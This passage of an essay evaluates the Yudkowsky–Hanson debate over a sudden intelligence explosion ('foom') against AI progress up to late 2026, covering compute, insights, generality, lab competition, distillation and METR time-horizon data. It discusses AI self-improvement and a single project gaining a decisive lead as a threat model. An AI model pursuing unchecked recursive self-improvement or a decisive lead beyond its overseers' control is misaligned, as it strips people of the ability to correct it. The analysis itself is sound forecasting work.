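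Better algorithms were therefore a poor substitute for hardware. With 10^16 calculations, which would take a good 2008 desktop about two days, all the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for might improve efficiency only about twentyfold. A lone programmer who had known about the transformer in 2008 would have gained little from it on the machine Yudkowsky had in mind.

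Yudkowsky has since said that recent results did depend on huge amounts of compute, but that this was "due to cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science. He may be right about what is possible in principle, but this is a weak defence of his forecast, because researchers had the same limitations in 2008, when he was predicting what they would build.

Researchers may also have needed computing power to arrive at the insights. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers may have to run a large experiment before they can tell that the idea is good, which could slow a self-improving AI as well.

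### Ten insights or thousands

During the 2011 debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky estimated that "there's probably about ten more insights" for researchers to discover. He based this on a comparison of what cognitive scientists understood with what they didn't, taking Judea Pearl's mathematical work on cause and effect as an example of one insight. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. A few minutes later he said that "one or two" might be enough, but he was then discussing how many architectural insights would let an AI in a basement outcompete the rest of the world. Hanson thought that useful tools took thousands of small insights.

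A few big ideas do explain much of what happened next. The transformer alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain in the table, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller changes each produced a gain of less than a factor of 1.5. They describe long periods of refinement broken by rare changes of design. This pattern is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a steady accumulation of equal steps.

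Scaling itself was another big idea. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors fell along a predictable curve as its size, data and compute increased, so developers could estimate what a hundred-million-dollar training run would achieve before paying for it. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that others were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and corrected the balance between the two. That correction is in the second row of the table.

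The third was to apply reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its own successes and failures, to language models working on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning was decades old, but it became far more useful once the models could already make a reasonable attempt. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Ho and a colleague estimated that the change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute used for the initial training on text. Developers also let reasoning models do more computing for each answer, so some of this gain again comes from hardware.

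By this count, Yudkowsky's "about ten" looks reasonable. But he expected insights into the nature of intelligence, similar to Pearl's work on causality, and none of these ideas is much like that. The transformer's inventors designed it to translate between languages, and they had no theory of the mind that predicted how far it would go. Others needed about six years and vastly more computing power to get from there to GPT-4. Research on scaling showed them how best to spend money on a network that nobody fully understood.

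The short list also leaves out work that the big ideas needed to succeed. Some methods barely reduce the compute a model needs but keep a large training run from breaking down halfway. Others divide one model among thousands of chips, or rearrange its calculations so that they finish sooner. Such methods hardly appear in a measure that counts only calculations. 1a3orn recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred or so little things.

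1a3orn didn't award this item to either Yudkowsky or Hanson, and later evidence doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on what counts as an insight. Yudkowsky was closer about how uneven the gains would be, and Hanson was closer about the work needed to make a machine that people could use. The number of insights matters less for foom than whether a single insight could bring a huge gain on existing hardware, and the biggest insight so far did not.

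### Knowledge typed in by hand

Hanson's clearest mistake in the debate was praising Cyc, which he did because of his emphasis on knowledge. Cyc is a database of common-sense facts that its staff write in a formal language. They record that Bob works as an engineer, for example, by linking a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineers with a third symbol meaning "works as". A program called an inference engine then combines such facts into chains of proof. The company now says the database contains about 25 million statements.

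Lenat, who started Cyc, thought that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He wanted people to enter facts by hand until the system knew enough to learn by reading. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found this view reasonable, called the size and scope of the database "truly spectacular", and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. But he added that Cyc still had only a small fraction of our common sense, so it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

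Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's content "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought nothing in it would be connected to the real world. Hanson replied that this was a terrible test for knowledge, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody scrambled all the words they spoke and heard.

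Cyc never reached the stage of learning quickly by reading. By 2011 Hanson admitted that it "still doesn't learn fast", and wondered whether it needed more content or Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. The format was a large part of the problem, because much of common sense consists of loose expectations about what usually goes with what, which people use constantly but could never list as rules. A language model learns by reading from the start and picks up these expectations from examples, and no leading developer has needed Cyc's database.

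Language models would pass one version of Yudkowsky's test. They receive text as arbitrarily numbered fragments, and if engineers shuffled the numbers before training, a model would learn just as much. It learns about Paris from how people use the word across a huge body of writing. Yudkowsky was right that a label contains no knowledge, and right about Cyc. But Lenat and Hanson were right that AI was short of knowledge, and most of what it needed was already in ordinary text.

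### Games without human players to copy

The two men also disagreed about how far an AI would depend on what people already knew. Hanson argued in 2011 that a machine alone in a basement would stay far behind the rest of the world unless it could somehow inherit the contents of our heads. He said the rest of us would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains and left in a forest, because we have so much more to build on. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees know things we don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but that this doesn't put them ahead of us in any science.

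AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind released in 2017, is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. It was given the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than its neural network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network so that its first guesses would be closer to the search results. Within three days it had surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Its predecessor, which had started by imitating human players, was weaker.

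Yudkowsky thought this showed how little accumulated human skill was worth. He recognised that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn all it needs by playing itself. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the rules determine who has won. An AI can't find out whether a drug works by playing against itself. Yudkowsky replied that anyone relying on this difference should write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

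1a3orn offered two later games as evidence for Hanson, writing that neither DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program nor OpenAI's *Dota 2* program could train without starting from human data. This is wrong about *Dota 2*, because Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. They contrast it with the *StarCraft* program, AlphaStar, whose training used statistics from recordings of human games. *Dota 2* is much messier than Go, since players can't see the whole map and a match runs to about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five therefore extends Yudkowsky's evidence beyond simple board games.

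OpenAI Five learned its tactics for itself, but human knowledge did get into it in another way. Its developers used their familiarity with *Dota 2* to choose rewards for things like collecting resources, as well as for winning. They considered these extra rewards important to its success. They also wrote fixed rules for which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters.

### From human text to checked attempts

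Programs that could do many different things came from the opposite approach. Developers trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and their rivals to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and in the process the models gained ability in law, programming and cookery. The choice of text mattered a great deal. 1a3orn pointed out that Google's 2023 paper on PaLM 2 lists 18 people who worked on the data, more than it lists for the architecture. On this evidence, Hanson was right that a capable machine would first have to learn much of what people know.

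Yudkowsky had allowed for the use of human writing. At Jane Street he described an AI that "sucks a lot of information off the Internet" and absorbs it very quickly. But in his account, the AI starts reading only after a team has found the key insights and built it to understand what it reads. With language models, the order was reversed. Before training, a transformer is a set of random numbers that can't understand anything, and it acquires the ability to understand from the text.

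Architecture still mattered, because a learner has to be able to use the information available to it. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo ape who grew up among people and learned a surprising amount but never became a scientist. Similarly, an LSTM learns less from the same text than a transformer does. Architecture, compute and human knowledge each made the others more valuable.

Since 2024, developers have revived some of AlphaGo Zero's method to train reasoning models. A developer starts with a model trained on text and gives it a mathematics problem or a programming task. The model makes many attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. The model is learning from text that no person wrote, and the method does not limit it to solutions people have already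 found.

This weakens Hanson's case but doesn't reverse it. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a beginner's game of Go ends with a winner. A language model that started from random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Training on human writing first allows some of its attempts to succeed. People also choose the problems and write many of the programs that check the answers, and no such program exists for work such as running a school. Yudkowsky would have a much stronger claim to this item if a developer trained a general-purpose model entirely on its own attempts, with no human text.

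## Did AI turn out general, and did one small project build it?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what capable AI would look like and who would make it. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky expected that any machine with humanlike skill at one demanding job could learn many others. He took Hanson to expect a large population of specialized AIs instead.

### One model for many jobs

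Language models fit Yudkowsky's forecast much better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them on an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and each model takes all the tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and financial trading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It also leads tests of building interactive 3D scenes and planning a robot's actions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

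Yudkowsky made an exception for machines like Deep Blue, which beat people at chess without thinking as people do. DeepMind's AlphaFold is a modern example. It predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could, but it can't decide which protein is worth studying or design an experiment, so it isn't the humanlike specialist that Yudkowsky ruled out.

The general models do have strong and weak subjects. Lee compares two of them on Epoch AI's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude. The best overall score on that index has recently risen by about three points every two or three months, so this specialisation is very mild.

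Models also became useful in many jobs while still falling short in some of them, which is more generality than Yudkowsky's argument required. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

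Yudkowsky clearly did better on this point than the view he attributed to Hanson. It is less certain how badly Hanson himself did, because his own account of competing AI developers left open whether each AI would be a specialist.

### Further than Yudkowsky argued

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky said that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist. By his account, Hanson thought developers would have to train AI separately in many fields, because little of what it learned in one would carry over to another. Yudkowsky said the outcome was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than he had argued AI would be.

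1a3orn found a forecast in the debate that AI would be general, but no clear forecast that its design would be simple. Yudkowsky did say that only a few insights separated the AI of his day from human ability. But as 1a3orn points out, a machine that depends on a few insights can still be complicated, just as rockets are complicated even though steering one takes only a few basic ideas.

Yudkowsky's own wording supports this reading, because if reality went further than he had argued, he hadn't predicted how far it would go. In 2008 he compared the mind to an economy with production lines, in which specialised parts of the brain pass information to one another to produce a single human skill. GPT-3's designers built no such parts. They stacked 96 layers with nearly the same layout, and any division of labour among the layers developed during training. 1a3orn thinks AlphaGo, which combined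 a search procedure with two networks, was probably more complex than GPT-3, though it could only play Go.

GPT-3 would still have surprised someone who expected many narrow AI systems more than it surprised a reader of Yudkowsky, so he deserves credit for expecting AI to be general. GPT-3's simple design is less helpful to the rest of his argument. Rivals can easily copy a simple design, and if its abilities come mostly from scale, whoever can buy the most chips has the advantage.

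### The team in the basement

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". He imagined a team "a lot like the sort of wannabe AI programming teams you see nowadays" that would find some deep insights, combine them with published ones and keep working until it had an AI clever enough to reprogram itself.

Hanson compared this to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents submarines, undersea cities and advanced weapons with a few helpers. He said real innovators had never got so far ahead. Edinburgh gained something from joining the Industrial Revolution early, but it needed to work with the rest of northern Europe to build things, and other places could copy it. He thought about half of the spread of farming came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them or marrying into their communities.

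Anthropic, which makes Claude, started as a small project and became a very large one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public, mentions seven co-founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. It raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

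The company also has more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz explains was mostly an accounting effect. The company's rising value increased what it owed on paper to investors who held notes, while its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

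Author lists are a rough guide to how many people the work takes. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, the 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000. A handful of people could still have a very important idea, as Yudkowsky expected, but the eight people behind the transformer used Google's computers and published their results. Turning the transformer into a leading model took far more people and money.

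Unlike Hanson's secretive UberTool, these companies sell one model while they build the next, and the sales help pay for it. Hanson was much closer to right on this item, though Yudkowsky had allowed for a rich developer with huge amounts of hardware.

A few people can still control a large project. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can elect most of the board. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also puts recursive self-improvement at the core of its business plan in the filing and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. Large companies have taken up the aim of Yudkowsky's small institute and are competing to achieve it.

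### How close the competitors are

No developer has a commanding lead among the models available to customers. The table shows each leading company's best score on Artificial Analysis's index. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis's launch of the index's fifth version and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The November figures for Anthropic and Google come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

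| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Google went from eight points behind to first place in a day by releasing one model, though only to selected users. Anthropic regained the lead less than three weeks later. The ranking also depends on the test, since Kan and colleagues put OpenAI's model first in the same month.

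Other developers are months behind. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a proprietary model had first reached each open model's score. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released it in November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

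The delay varies with the subject, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one in cybersecurity. The gap in points is even less stable. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are secret, so the older, more public tests may have overstated open models' abilities. The new tests may also measure different skills.

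These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a company's best internal model were six months ahead of its public one, an open model three months behind the public model would be nine months behind the internal one. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores earlier in private. The public figures therefore show how closely competitors follow one another's products, but they may understate the leaders' advantage in research.

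Hanson's picture of many competitors fits this market better than Yudkowsky's picture of a single project. Yudkowsky could still be right that one AI would pull away during a foom, since a close race could come just before one. But its developer would have to gain an overwhelming lead during the takeoff, with well-funded rivals only weeks or months behind when it began.

### What one AI can pass to another

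Yudkowsky expected little of an AI's knowledge or improvements to spread to other AIs. In 2011 he compared AI projects to species, which share genes only with their own kind. Every project he knew of had its own design, and he said that sharing between projects would remain difficult unless this "changes drastically".

The field did change drastically. Nearly all leading language models are now transformers, which also handle images and speech. A way to train transformers faster can help developers in all these fields, so in Yudkowsky's comparison, most developers now belong to the same species. 1a3orn credits Hanson with foreseeing this convergence.

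Predictions about moving knowledge between AI systems are harder to score because engineers can do it in several ways. The easiest is to reuse a whole trained network. For example, a developer can download an open-weight model and train it further on legal documents without first teaching it English. Developers have also connected language models to networks trained on photographs, so that one system can discuss images.

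Merging two networks is more limited. Suppose an engineer makes two copies of a trained model, then trains one further on medicine and the other on law. Averaging each number in the first copy with the matching number in the second can produce a model with some of both skills. If the engineer had trained the two models separately from random starting numbers, averaging would usually ruin them, even if they had the same design, because the matching numbers would serve different functions.

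In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble exchanging knowledge directly, even if they ran the same code, unless they shared a design and their makers had planned for such exchanges. He was right that sharing a design isn't enough, but his exception was somewhat too narrow, because today's networks can exchange knowledge directly if they come from the same trained parent, even when nobody planned it.

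Distillation avoids the problem. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model thousands of questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The student learns from ordinary text, so the two models can have different designs and nobody has to translate the teacher's internal concepts. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train six smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta.

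Distillation partly fits another of Yudkowsky's remarks, that as computing became cheaper, it would get easier for AIs to share data and each do their own learning. Developers do this constantly. But he was thinking of raw data, such as a database of chess games, whereas a teacher model's worked answers contain much of what that model has learned. A student model trained on those answers can acquire years of another developer's progress without exchanging any "cognitive content" in Yudkowsky's sense.

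He also suspected that sharing would get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and then easier again. So far, distillation has worked better with more capable teacher models because their answers are fuller and more accurate.

Yudkowsky was right about the direct exchange of knowledge between separately trained minds, but Hanson was right about how far knowledge would spread by other routes. Hanson's point matters more for locality, because a rival benefits from a leader's progress however the knowledge reaches it. Hanson was also right about improvements in design, where Yudkowsky has no similar defence.

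### When developers stop sharing

Much of this spread happened because researchers published their methods, but the leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. When the company released o1 the next year, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. A summary gives rivals much less to distil than the full reasoning would. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were also withholding models far more powerful than their public ones.

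Secrecy slows rivals but hasn't stopped them. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published its own method for training a reasoning model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score. DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that the approach could work, so they knew what kind of method to look for. A company that hid both the method and the model would reveal much less.

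This trend could make progress more local, but through secrecy rather than the incompatible designs Yudkowsky expected. A company that wants to keep its improvements to itself now has to hide them.

A delay of a few months could also matter much more if AI speeds up research. If the leader progresses ten times as fast as today, a competitor 93 days behind would be missing about two and a half years of progress at the present rate. So Hanson's success on sharing is good evidence about a takeoff that lasts years, but much weaker evidence about a foom that lasts days, because rivals would have no time to copy the leader.

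### AI before emulated brains

Hanson also thought whole-brain emulation slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. 1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky on this in 2023, when AI was "well on its way" and emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. General AI systems have since become far more capable. Emulation needs a detailed scan of a brain, a model of how its cells behave and enough computing power to simulate them all. In October 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each cell responds to its neighbours.

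Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation, which matters mostly for Hanson's picture of the future. Hanson wanted to get the contents of people's heads into machines, and scanning brains was one way to do it. Developers found it cheaper to train networks on what people had written. A company with enough chips can run as many copies of the resulting models as it likes, and the ability to make copies is also what made emulated workers so important in Hanson's economic forecast.

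## Did AI pass through the human range suddenly?

AI has reached human ability in many kinds of mental work, but foom also requires it to pass that level suddenly. Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* lists three futures that his argument allowed and several that it ruled out. We can compare the list with what language models have done since GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

### The futures Yudkowsky allowed

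Two of the futures the argument allows have not happened. In one, programmers with little insight into intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then takes off. In the other, programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that changes itself only in ways they can prove safe.

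The remaining future that Yudkowsky's view allowed is much closer to what has happened. In it, programmers with partial insight build a mind that does many things well but can't modify itself, let alone work on AI theory. They improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. Yudkowsky supposed that extra hardware alone couldn't make this mind foom. He thought this future less likely, and conceded that it would count against him "to some degree".

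Two of the futures he ruled out also concern the climb through the human range. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck. Nobody has built an AI that improved itself this way. In the other, programmers push a mind to roughly human level, then to that of a very smart human, then a little beyond any human. The mind keeps improving smoothly, but it never understands its own workings and never undergoes an intelligence explosion.

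GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit the future that Yudkowsky considered possible but unlikely. People did nearly all the work of improving them, using enormous amounts of hardware, and neither model could have redesigned itself. By his own standard, this counts partly against his view. It would count much more heavily if later models had passed very smart humans while people were still doing most of the work to improve them.

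### From a dull human to Einstein

Yudkowsky had a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly even without self-improvement. In 2008 he argued that people imagine a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, because those are the minds they are used to comparing. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond ours, the two sit at almost the same point. An AI moving along that scale at a steady speed would look stupid for a long time, then seem to jump from dull to brilliant.

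The history of games gives some reason to doubt that AI passed through the human range suddenly. A chess program first entered human tournaments in 1967, when it played like a weak club player, and thirty years passed before one beat the world champion in a match. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year from 1980 to 2015, according to figures that Christiano and colleagues discussed in 2021. They moved through the top of the human range faster, from strong amateur level in 2012 to beating one of the world's best professionals in 2016, which Yudkowsky called "a HELL of a leap for 4 years".

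Two people can have nearly identical brain anatomy, yet one's abilities can be much harder for engineers to match than the other's. The human range may therefore be tiny in biological terms and still take decades to cross. But chess and Go programs were narrow, and Yudkowsky was thinking of general intelligence, so language models are a better test of his claim.

### The length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. Researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

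The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

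| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year would require eleven doublings, or nearly four years at that rate.

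This progress is very fast but steady. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models might leap to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up since the first reasoning models may not extend to work that is hard to check.

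The time horizon estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks she thought that was much too conservative. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although a consistent error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

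A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a rapid rise over the first range may reflect only a small improvement in the AI.

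### From multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress in mathematics can be measured over a wider range, from school arithmetic to problems no one had solved. In 2020 GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, and a year later models from Google and OpenAI reached gold.

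In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

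The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. Nobody has a version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

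The blogger Scott Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. The real climb from GPT-3's arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis took more than six years, and the last stage, from an Olympiad gold onwards, took sixteen months. Sixteen months is much longer than "weeks or hours", but short compared with the six decades AI researchers needed to reach GPT-3. In mathematics, at least, this fits Yudkowsky's picture of a long approach to the human range and a short crossing of it fairly well.

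The proof looks weaker as evidence for foom, because people were involved at every stage and Claude didn't get that far by rewriting itself. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

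By 2021 Yudkowsky also allowed that AI might pass through the human range more slowly. Cotra recalled him saying that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo, and he agreed. The record in mathematics is much closer to the second figure, but the forecast was so broad that few outcomes would have contradicted it.

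### The Olympiad wager

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave a chance of 16% or more, which Christiano later counted as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those years, and the terms included a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

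Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when the Google and OpenAI models each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. The one problem both models missed was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so his 4% forecast held up better.

Under the scoring rule described earlier, a gold doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about a tenth. Both had thought a gold unlikely, Yudkowsky less so. Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable to change one's opinion of them very little.

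Christiano had also said beforehand that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors set the pace of progress, rather than gradual increases in model size. But he thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on theorem proving.

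The gold medal is weak evidence of a sudden jump. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. DeepMind had also reached silver a year earlier. The medal shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but he and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether it would improve suddenly.

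### Strong at proofs, weak at judgement

The models that help to prove famous conjectures are still poor at some things that ordinary researchers do. METR's latest update, published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year ago.

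Results from real work inside AI companies are similar. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such figures with estimates that extend METR's trend to recent models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

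METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and METR warns that models do worse on messier tasks. Much of the recent progress also came from training on checked attempts, which works best where checking is easy. The gap that Naam found is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong about the tasks it covers. But it does mean that a model with a twelve-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for twelve hours.

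This unevenness makes it hard to say when AI passed through the human range, or whether it has. Computers passed us at arithmetic in the 1940s. Language models passed most people at recalling facts several years ago and nearly everyone at contest mathematics in 2025, but they haven't yet passed good researchers at choosing what to study. The line from the village idiot to Einstein assumes that a mind has one level of intelligence, so it has no obvious place for a model that can find the missing step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can't design a useful test.

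Yudkowsky's list of futures has the same difficulty. In mathematics, programmers have pushed AI well beyond the average human ability that he allowed and into territory that he excluded, but they haven't done so in research judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A defender could say that AI doesn't yet understand its own workings well enough for us to expect foom, and could point to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as a sign that the feedback is starting.

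That defence is reasonable for now, but each smooth improvement weakens it. If models came to match the best AI researchers at judgement as well as at proofs, and then kept improving only as fast as people could improve them, the future that the argument ruled out would have happened.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected language models to become. He had not thought developers would get so far by adding more layers to a transformer, though he noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed whether it had done anything else. This matters because the future he considered possible differs from the one he ruled out mainly in how far people can improve an AI that doesn't redesign itself.

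### The economic effects so far

The gradualists also have a failed prediction to explain. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became superhuman, but an AI that helps to settle the most famous problem in mathematics has arrived before either of the doublings of world output in his test.

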